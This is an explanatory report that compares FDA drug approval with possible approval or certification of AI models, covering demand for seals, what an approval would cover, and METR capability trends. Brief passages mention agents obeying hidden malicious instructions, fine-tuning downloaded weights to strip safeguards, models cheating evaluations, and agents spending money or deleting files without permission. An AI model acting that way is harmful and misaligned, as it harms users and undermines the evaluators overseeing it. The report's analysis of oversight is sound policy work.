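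Doctors hesitated to prescribe Aduhelm because the evidence of benefit was weak, and insurers blocked or restricted coverage, according to WBUR (2024). Biogen halved the price in December 2021. Medicare, which Biogen had expected to cover more than 85% of patients, then limited coverage to those in certain clinical trials. Biogen largely stopped marketing the drug in 2022 and wrote off $275 million of inventory. In January 2024 it dropped the drug altogether. Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen discontinues development and sales of aducanumab for AD* (2024) reported that Biogen said it wanted to concentrate on other Alzheimer's treatments, and that safety and effectiveness were not the reason.

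Price and coverage clearly contributed to Aduhelm's failure, so the case doesn't show how much doubt about the FDA's judgement mattered on its own. But sales had already been tiny for seven months when Medicare proposed national limits on coverage in January 2022, and those limits also reflected doubt about whether the drug helped patients. Permission to sell was worth little to Biogen because the people who prescribed and paid for drugs did not accept that the FDA had good reason to grant it.

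Medicare still relied on the FDA's usual standard for approval, but discounted the weaker standard used for accelerated approval. Leqembi, another drug against amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and at first fell under the same limits. When the FDA gave it full approval that July, on evidence that it slowed patients' decline, Medicare widened its coverage. Managed Healthcare Executive attributes much of Aduhelm's difficulty to Medicare's insistence on full approval. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a later federal review, found problems with three of the 24 drugs it examined, which suggests that Aduhelm was not typical.

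### Departures and disputed decisions in 2025 and 2026

The administration's staff cuts in 2025 left the FDA short of people. In November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its leaders also changed repeatedly. Richard Pazdur, a respected cancer specialist, took charge of drug reviews in November 2025 and announced his retirement within weeks. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

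President Trump announced in August that he would put Heidi Overton, a White House aide, in charge of the FDA, but Sara Brenner became acting commissioner in December instead. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

Some decisions raised doubts about whether the FDA was applying one standard. In September 2025 Trump promoted leucovorin, an old drug, as a treatment for autism, and the FDA moved to approve it for a related deficiency based on published cases. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Inconsistency?* contrasted the agency's acceptance of leucovorin's large apparent effect with its demand for a new trial of another drug, idebenone. A large effect can justify approval on less evidence, so the contrast alone doesn't prove favouritism. But Trump's support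 for leucovorin made it harder to believe that the FDA had considered only the evidence.

Makary's voucher scheme, which the FDA suspended in November 2026, raised a similar problem. It promised decisions within one or two months for drugs that served "national priorities", one of which was affordability. In November 2025 Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for weight-loss drugs as part of agreements with Trump to lower prices. Lower prices may benefit patients, but they aren't evidence that a drug is safe or that reviewers can judge it faster.

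Newsday's opinion article *FDA turmoil* (2026) accused the administration of tying certain approvals to politics. In the Fortune commentary *Trust in the FDA is collapsing*, Tian and several co-authors (2026) wrote that a century's worth of trust was disappearing in two years. Other critics still thought the agency too strict. In March, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) criticised its delays and denials, including its rejection of ONS-5010, the Outlook drug that European regulators had accepted.

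Polls show a fall in trust, but it began before these events. In June 2023, KFF found that 65% of adults trusted the FDA at least a fair amount to make the right health recommendations. In January 2025, it found that 53% did. The second poll took place just before Trump returned to office, so his new administration's actions can't explain that drop. The question also covered health advice in general, which many people may have associated with the pandemic more than with new drugs. Trust also fell sharply between 2000 and 2006, and companies kept seeking approval.

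The agency's output changed less than its leadership. Pink Sheet found that median review times for new drugs in 2025 stayed close to their targets and that the number of approvals remained high. But by the start of 2026, submissions to the centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products had plunged. Companies may have become wary of the centre, or they may have had fewer products ready.

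Investors reacted to some of the departures. Moderna's shares fell by about 9% on the first trading day after news that Peter Marks, the chief vaccine regulator, was leaving. Biotechnology shares ended 2025 well above where they had started, though takeovers and lower interest rates helped. Companies were still paying high prices in 2026 for the priority review vouchers that Congress created, which shows that permission to sell remained extremely valuable. Those prices are weak evidence of whether doctors trusted the FDA.

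## Who would want an approval seal for an AI model?

Drug approval kept most of its commercial value when trust in the FDA fell, because companies still needed it to sell their drugs. American law doesn't require a general-purpose AI model to win approval before release, so a seal's value would depend entirely on how much buyers, insurers and officials relied on it. Businesses and hospitals have begun to seek private AI certificates, but these mostly cover an organisation's procedures or a single product built on a model. Buyers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

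### Businesses

A company can try out a customer-service program for a week, but it may not see the rare failures, and it can't check how the supplier tested the underlying model. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, call this a market for lemons. In a survey they cite of 56 venture capitalists, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey was small, and the paper citing it proposes certification. The survey suggests that investors could use someone else's judgement, but not that they would pay for it.

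The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems, and private auditors check that the company does so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft all hold the certificate, according to CEPA, a think tank that calls it AI's first global trust mark. But the auditors don't certify that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude, so their work is closer to a factory inspection than to drug approval.

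Few organisations have the certificate so far. NovelVista, a training company, cites estimates of about 350 by mid-2026, though nobody keeps an official count. ISO (2025) counted 96,709 certificates in 2024 for its information security standard, which is 18 years older and is something many companies expect of their suppliers. Some companies may also adopt the AI standard because it would be useful to them even if no customer asked for a certificate. A spokesman for Synthesia, which makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards gave the company a structure for managing risk.

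AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, programs that take actions for a user, such as sending emails or issuing refunds. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance. Testers check, for example, whether an agent invents facts or obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a message. More than 60 security chiefs and leaders from Fortune 500 companies belong to the consortium behind the standard, according to the audit firm Schellman. Such people often decide which software their companies may buy, so their interest is a sign of demand, but joining a consortium is a much smaller commitment than turning away an uncertified supplier.

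Suppliers to finance departments have been among the first to get certified. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported certificates for the audit software company Fieldguide in May and the accounting software company BlackLine in November. In October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined with AIUC to offer an independent review of AI systems' business risks. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against AIUC-1, lists the much larger firms BDO and Grant Thornton as fellow auditors.

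AIUC has mixed incentives. It writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it earns more when more agents pass. One of its founders told Fortune (2025) that "insurance & standards go hand-in-hand". An insurer loses money if it certifies a carelessly made product, but that gives AIUC a reason to be strict only about losses its policies cover.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers may be incompetent or captured, and gives the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. The websites had kept displaying its seal.

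### Hospitals and banks

Hospitals can now get several AI certificates, but these judge how the hospital uses AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate that covers governance, data management and monitoring, among other areas. It does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

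Other bodies have followed. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) lists three companies that the accreditor URAC approved in August. In December the American College of Radiology announced a programme to assess how radiology departments choose and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

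Certifying the hospital makes sense, because the same model can be safe in a department that checks its output and dangerous in one that doesn't. Injured patients can also sue the hospital, so it bears much of the cost of a mistake. But a hospital with good procedures still has to judge the products it buys. The FDA reviews AI that counts as a medical device, which may not include a general-purpose model that drafts a doctor's notes. A seal would be most useful to a small hospital without the staff to test the model.

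Banks have a different reason to want outside evidence, which is to satisfy their regulators. Federal guidance from 2011 told banks to validate the models they relied on, including those they bought. Carpenter and Ezell note that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A seal could save a bank a great deal of work, but only if those examiners accepted it and the bank didn't have to repeat the tests. There is little public evidence so far that banks insist on AI certificates.

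### Insurers

Many ordinary business policies may cover losses from AI because they don't exclude them. Insurers are now adding exclusions. They asked Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, for ways to handle the risk, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for injuries, property damage and other harm arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley had already written a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

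Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 policy forms that insurers filed with state regulators between January and late April. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings on generative AI, and regulators had rejected fewer than 1%. However, an insurer may file a form and never use it. In July, a co-author of Verisk's exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

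The exclusions could create demand for a seal. The analysts who studied the filings expect some insurers to make exceptions for "disclosed and auditable AI use". The law firm Fenwick compares this with cyber insurance, which began as accidental cover under ordinary policies and became a separate product after insurers introduced exclusions. A business that lost its cover for AI would have a financial reason to choose a product that an insurer would accept.

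ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, told customers that its AIUC-1 certification had allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The claim comes from a company with a product to sell, and it doesn't include the cover's price or exclusions. But by its account, the certificate brought ElevenLabs a benefit that doesn't depend on customers' trust, much as FDA approval brings insurance coverage for a drug.

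### Ordinary users

People who use a chatbot at home are the least able to test it, but a seal may not impress them. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest it. Some saw an AI adviser certified by TÜV, which Germans know for its car inspections. Others saw an AI adviser that mathematicians had supposedly proved to work correctly, an AI adviser with no assurance, or a human adviser.

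| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The money was imaginary, and participants were told, accurately, that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, which may have removed much of its appeal. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that earlier studies of trust labels for AI also had mixed results, since one found that they increased trust and another found no effect.

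People seem to value a label more when it removes a specific loss. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 participants real money and the option of using a shopping assistant that would earn them more if they shared personal data. The data might then leak to a seller, who would offer them a worse deal. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 34% of those asked to share sensitive data used it. In a comparison group that faced an equally uncertain lottery instead of a leak, 56% used it.

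The researchers then offered participants a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round, a more complete guarantee than any real certifier could give. The label could be worth at most 15 coins (30 cents) to a participant. People who had used the assistant offered an average of 17.7 coins for the label, compared with 13.6 from those who had not. Participants in the lottery group offered about as much to avoid the lottery, so most people were probably paying to avoid losing money, not to protect their privacy.

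A label may also help people choose between AI systems without giving them the confidence to use AI more. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Seeing each system's accuracy score helped participants avoid the poor systems, but they didn't hand over tasks more often. Even participants with full information gave only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

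Warnings can have a similarly limited effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but did not make them any less convinced that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. If people respond to a seal the same way, a survey could find that the seal changed their opinion of a model even though it did little to protect them.

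### Harm to people who bought nothing

A patient who takes a bad drug bears much of the harm, so a trustworthy approval is worth a lot to that patient. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used the model. Suppose a seal shows that a developer's safeguards have reduced the yearly chance of a disaster by *d*. If the disaster would cost *H* and a buyer would bear a share *s* of that cost, the safeguards are worth:

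- to everyone = *dH*
- to the buyer = *sdH*

If the safeguards cut the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 2% a year to 1%, they are worth $100 million a year to society. A company that would bear one hundred-thousandth of the damage gains $1,000 a year. It gets this benefit whether or not it helps pay for the safeguards, so it has a reason to let others pay.

In practice, a buyer's choice may be worth even less than this. A company that moves its payroll to a certified model doesn't stop criminals from using an uncertified one. Switching makes a difference only if enough other customers do the same to make careless developers change. Safeguards can even make a model less attractive, because a model that refuses to help with hacking may also refuse a security team testing its own company's defences.

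People want vaccines partly for their own protection, though vaccines also protect people who don't take them. In the survey experiment on hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, people cared a great deal about how effective each one was. Governments added to that demand by paying for the vaccines, and some employers required them. Safeguards against biological weapons give the individual customer almost no comparable benefit, so demand for them would have to depend more on public money or rules.

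Some harms fall on both the buyer and the public. If an agent leaks a company's customer records, the customers suffer, but the company loses business and may face lawsuits. If an agent deletes files or spends money without permission, the company that deployed it is usually harmed first. Courts can also shift other people's losses onto the buyer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. A business that expects to pay for such mistakes has a reason to want an agent that makes fewer of them.

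This works only if the victim can trace the harm to the buyer. People injured by a biological weapon would have no claim against the millions of businesses that used the same model for ordinary work. They might sue the developer, so it would have more reason than its customers to want good safeguards. But the damage could exceed what the developer or its insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would still be too weak.

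A certifier could try to combine the two kinds of protection. Businesses would pay for a seal because it covered leaks and unreliable agents, and the same seal would require tests of whether the model helps people with weapons. But a competing certifier could leave out the weapons tests and charge less, and customers would lose nothing they cared about by accepting the cheaper seal. The combined seal would probably last only if the law, or a very large buyer, required both sets of tests.

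### Who could play the part of physicians?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulation depends on institutions that developed partly independently of the FDA, including licensed prescribers, courts and insurers. They found that the equivalents for AI were still at an early stage. Several groups could steer buyers toward approved models.

| Group | What it could withhold | Harms it has most reason to prevent |
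|---|---|---|
| Companies' security and purchasing staff | Their employer's business | Losses to the company and its customers |
| Professional bodies and auditors | A favourable report on how an organisation uses AI | Harm to patients or clients |
| Insurers | Cover, or a lower price for it | Losses under their own policies |
| Cloud companies and app stores | A place to sell | Damage to their own business |
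| Government buyers | Public contracts | Potentially any harm to the public |

None of these groups controls access to AI models the way physicians control access to prescription drugs, because anyone can open a chatbot without a prescription. Security staff at large companies come closest, because they can block software that employees want. But they answer to one employer and have little reason to reject a useful model just because a stranger might misuse it. The big cloud companies could affect far more users, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop models or have invested in companies that do.

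Insurers have sometimes encouraged safety well beyond the individual policyholder. In the 1890s, American fire insurers began to fund the testing of electrical products at what became Underwriters Laboratories. Because fire spreads between buildings, an insurer with policies across a city could expect to pay for the neighbours' losses too. Cyber insurers are in a somewhat similar position, since they cover many possible victims of AI-assisted attacks. But they usually have no contract with the attacker or the developer of the attacker's model, so they can't press for safety by refusing coverage, as a fire insurer could with a building that had unsafe wiring.

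Government buyers are best placed to demand tests for harms to third parties, since they are supposed to act for the public and can write the requirement into a contract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that demand for certification will be high in government and in regulated fields such as health. But a contract requirement affects only developers that want government business, and can't keep a dangerous model away from everyone else.

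### What developers might want besides belief

Some developers have asked for regulation directly. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to testimony reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Under his proposal, the agency could withdraw a licence, and independent experts would check that models met safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". His first request is therefore weak evidence of whether developers would defend an approval system once they had one.

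In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers work voluntarily with the federal government on matters such as testing models, in exchange for relief from state AI rules. This is the clearest evidence that developers want something in return for cooperating. Food companies had made a similar complaint about state laws before 1906. A developer could value a federal seal for that relief even if customers ignored it.

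Protection from lawsuits could be another reward. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed that private bodies certify AI models and that certified developers gain a defence against some injury claims. That June, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal bill to protect developers from certain lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used their products, provided the developers published technical details. The professionals would have remained responsible for using the products properly, much as physicians are with drugs. The bills show that some legislators were willing to offer legal protection in exchange for certification or disclosure, but they are weaker evidence of how much developers would accept in return.

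A certificate might also suit developers better than full disclosure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that publishing a system's weaknesses gives competitors, regulators and plaintiffs a guide to them, which a firm can avoid by saying little. A trusted certifier could examine the same information privately and publish only a verdict. Buyers would have to trust the certifier more, because they could check less for themselves.

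Access to markets is a stronger motive where a standard has some legal force. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published the first standard meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission recognises it, CEPA reports, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the relevant legal requirements. This gives companies a reason to comply that doesn't depend on buyers' opinions. However, the standard covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which the law defines mainly by how they are used, such as in hiring, so it isn't an approval of a general-purpose model.

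Large developers may also welcome costs that smaller rivals can't afford. CEPA expects big companies to absorb the cost of meeting both the European and the international standards, while small suppliers may struggle to pay consultants and auditors. The AI Now Institute warns that an FDA-style agency could create opportunities for industry capture and lead to "check-box certification". Neither point proves that developers support regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. Altman's 2023 proposal would have applied only above a certain level of capability. That would have spared most small companies, but it could still have burdened a new competitor trying to catch up with OpenAI.

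As with the early vaccine makers, developers' statements don't show which of these motives they have. A developer that mainly wanted buyers' trust should be willing to pay for strict tests even if its rivals could skip them, because passing would set it apart, whereas one that mainly wanted to burden rivals should want the tests only if they were compulsory. Developers have already paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification without being legally required to, which suggests that they value reassuring corporate customers. But that certificate doesn't put a model's release at risk, so it can't show whether developers would volunteer for tests that a valuable model might fail.

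## What would an AI approval cover, and how long would it stay valid?

A developer that submitted a model for approval would need to know which later changes the approval covered. Drug companies seldom face this question, because the pills they sell contain the same molecule that patients took in the trials. Both developers and their customers can change an AI model after it is tested. New models also come out every few months, while a standard FDA drug review takes ten months. The FDA has faced milder versions of both problems with medical software. It has tried vetting the developer instead of the product, and it has approved ranges of updates in advance.

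Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can say what the product is, knows which firms make it, can see when they develop or test something new, can stop most unapproved sales, and has tests that measure the main risks. They argue that frontier AI doesn't yet meet these conditions well, but that changes in law or the industry could bring it closer.

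### What counts as the same model?

The FDA regulates the molecule even more than the company. The law defines categories such as "investigational new drug", and officials have been strict about what counts as a new product, even when a company changed only the dose.

The AI product that people use has several parts, and different people can change each of them.

| Part | Example of a change | Who can make it |
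|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Training it further on chemistry papers | The developer, or anyone who can download the weights |
| Instructions that the model receives before a user's request | Telling it to act as a financial adviser | The developer, or a business that builds on the model |
| Tools and surrounding software | Letting it browse the web or run programs | The developer, a business or a user |
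| Safeguards | Loosening a filter that blocks questions about weapons | Whoever runs the model |

Identifying the weights themselves is easy. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, that in practice differs for every file. But a hash is a poor guide to risk. Altering one of a model's billions of weights changes the hash, even though the model may behave exactly as before. Connecting the model to the internet lets it do much more without changing the hash.

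Test results also depend on the software around the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives each model software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose this software for each model and adjust it before the main test. The score therefore measures the model and the software together, and someone with better software might get a higher score from the same model.

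A regulator could approve a model's weights alone, which would cover thousands of products but give buyers little information about any one of them. Or it could approve a complete service, including its tools and filters. Buyers would then know more, but the approval might lapse whenever the developer adjusted a filter.

This choice also affects what the regulator can learn after release. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same compound. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator can't pool reports about AI systems unless the systems are similar enough to compare. If a developer has updated its model six times in a year, a report of harm in January may be of little use in judging the version in use in December.

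### Known firms, hidden models

The firms that train the most capable models are mostly well known, because training costs so much. Cheaper methods could bring in many smaller developers, but the FDA has coped with large numbers of firms. By June 2026 it had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, from 559 groups of manufacturers, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Those manufacturers had to go to the FDA to sell their devices legally.

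Deciding which firm should be responsible for a product is harder when one company trains the model and another puts it to use. Drug law partly solves this problem by making the company that applies for approval, called the sponsor, responsible for the drug even if someone else discovered it. A business that built an AI medical adviser on another company's model could likewise sponsor the adviser. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that such businesses often lack the expertise to test a model thoroughly, and that the model's developer may keep the necessary information secret.

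Companies can't easily hide the development of a drug, because they need hospitals and patients for trials and insurers to pay for the product. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, so companies that rent out computing power could notice it. Noticing it would be harder if developers found ways to get the same abilities from less computing power.

A regulator that checked models only before sale would miss the ones that developers use themselves. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and poses little danger, but an unreleased model can write software and do research for its developer every day, and a thief could copy it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according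 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. This shows that an outside body can examine a company's internal use of AI if the company consents. But other researchers could not check most of the reasoning, so they had to rely on METR's reputation.

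The FDA's control over drugs begins before the first human trial. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an even earlier checkpoint for AI, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A firm would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. To get it, the firm would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop during training, and agree to safety and security measures. During training, the regulator and the firm would agree on the requirements for release and the tests for each one.

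Such a rule would legally cover internal use, but it would be difficult to enforce because employees can start using a model without any sale or shipment for an inspector to notice. The same proposal lists unauthorised internal use among its main challenges and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

### Downloadable and foreign models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. People can copy them without leaving records like the sales slips that led FDA staff to the elixir in 1937, and can train the model further to weaken its safeguards. A cautious regulator would therefore have to judge a downloadable model as if it had no safeguards. Researchers are working on models that resist harmful modification, but Carpenter and Ezell leave open how far this could solve the problem.

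Downloadable weights make testing easier. METR has measured several Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. To test such models, it needs a hosting company that runs them correctly and doesn't keep METR's private test questions. An evaluator could publish a verdict on a downloadable model without the developer's cooperation, but people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

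Foreign drug companies seek FDA approval because they want to sell in the United States and officials can stop unapproved shipments. But Americans can download a foreign AI model, which leaves no shipment to stop. Developers might also move to countries with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell argue that shared rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs because harm from AI could spread across borders. They see some reason for optimism in Europe, which long had weaker drug standards than the United States. Over decades, it moved towards the American standards instead of pulling them down.

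A refusal could be useful even if it covered only some models. Suppose a regulator blocks a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and downloadable models are eight months behind. The public would get a model of similar ability about eight months later. In the meantime, software companies could use the blocked model, under supervision, to find and fix many of the flaws. The refusal would only delay the danger, so its value would depend on what people did with the extra time.

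### How far would AI advance during a review?

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that trend continues, the time horizon of the newest models grows over a review of *t* months by a factor of:

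- 2^(*t*/3.6)

The doubling time estimate is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The last column below shows the effect of a 10% change in either direction.

| Length of review | Growth in time horizon | With a doubling time 10% longer or shorter |
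|---|---|---|
| 10 months (standard drug review) | 6.9 times | 5.8 to 8.5 times |
| 6 months (priority drug review) | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| 30 days (the most that the June 2026 executive order asks for) | 1.21 times | 1.19 to 1.23 times |
| 2 weeks | 1.09 times | 1.08 to 1.10 times |

The best public models can now do tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If this trend continues, the newest models at the end of a ten-month review would be able to do tasks of about 185 hours, or more than a month of full-time work.

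The verdict on the older model can still be right. If reviewers correctly found that a model couldn't plan a cyberattack by itself, the same weights with the same tools still can't. But many customers may have moved to newer models that nobody has reviewed, so the approval would cover less of what people use. Better tools could also make the old model more capable than it was during the tests.

A verdict that compares a model with its rivals can become easier to defend over time. If reviewers decide that a model gives criminals little help beyond what they could get from other public models, that extra help shrinks further as the other models improve.

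Delay would also use up a larger share of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. A new drug usually has years of protected sales ahead of it after a ten-month review. A model that waited ten months might launch when foreign competitors already had much better ones. If every American developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind the others, but the models they used internally would be far ahead of anything the public could buy.

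An AI review need not take ten months, though. FDA reviewers work through years of evidence from patients, while evaluators can finish many AI tests in days. METR says that a time horizon evaluation typically takes it at least one to two weeks, including time to fix faulty tasks and check for cheating. Evaluators would have to answer many more questions for a full approval, but they could work on several at once.

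Task length is also only a rough measure of what a regulator cares about. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. So a sevenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

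Models also do better when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, though METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It compares the task length estimated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The estimate for September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying real tasks of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the METR-based projections.

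These slower trends matter most for approvals for ordinary office work, where success is often a matter of judgement. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker's program can automatically check whether it has broken into a computer. A regulator might therefore need to repeat its cybersecurity tests more often than the rest of its review.

### The Pre-Cert pilot: approving the developer

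If products change too quickly to review, a regulator could examine the company that makes them. The FDA tried this with medical software in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which ran from July 2017 to September 2022. The agency would appraise a company's practices, then decide whether a product needed a review before sale. Any review would be shorter than usual, and the company would monitor the product's performance in use, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* explains. A company's reputation with the FDA, which had informally helped Merck win quick drug approvals, would have become an official part of the process.

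Only nine companies took part in the FDA's software precertification pilot. Under federal law, an agency generally needs the White House budget office's permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports that staff identified 250 possible measures of a company's performance, such as complaints, defects, security and how often it had to return to an earlier version of its software. Data on how well a company's processes worked were more informative than its written procedures alone, which is a reason for caution about AI certificates that rely heavily on documents.

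FDA staff also prepared mock applications in which the appraisal replaced some of the usual evidence. The real applications went through normal review, so the experiment couldn't affect what reached patients. Reviewers found that either a brief statement that the company had passed or a full report could work. Medium-length summaries were the least useful and "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal. Because a brief statement depends on readers' trust, an AI evaluator without an established reputation would probably need to publish the full report.

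The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot soon ran into legal limits. The agency could formally use the new approach only for devices in its De Novo process, which is for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, so it had few products to study. Any special requirements it set for one participant's device would also have applied to other companies' similar devices. It also couldn't require participants to supply extra information. The FDA concluded that the programme wasn't practical under existing law. At least one expert had warned the agency about this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

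New legal powers would not have solved everything, because the FDA found that appraising a company couldn't replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the individual product for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for high-risk and novel devices. The finding comes from nine companies that volunteered and were probably more confident in their practices than average, so it may understate the need for product reviews.

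An appraisal of an AI developer could reasonably cover how the company protects its weights, records changes and responds to reports of harm, and the regulator wouldn't have to examine these again for every release. But a new frontier model is almost by definition a novel product, so the appraisal couldn't establish what it can do. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies have strong incentives to behave well towards the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. Frequent releases would give AI developers a similar incentive, since a developer that misled its regulator might need that regulator's approval again within months.

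### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has had more success with "predetermined change control plans", which it first described in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. A company submits its plan with the application for the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

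- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, isn't binding. By law, though, a change must follow the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use, and anything beyond that needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The FDA also recommends that a plan include only a "limited number" of changes, FDA Law Blog noted.

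*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The makers introduced the update under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. They retrained the program and tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used for training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The makers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

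*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted such plans in only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The low share doesn't prove that companies disliked the plans, because the FDA finished its guidance on them only that December. Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had already authorised plans through all three of its main routes for devices.

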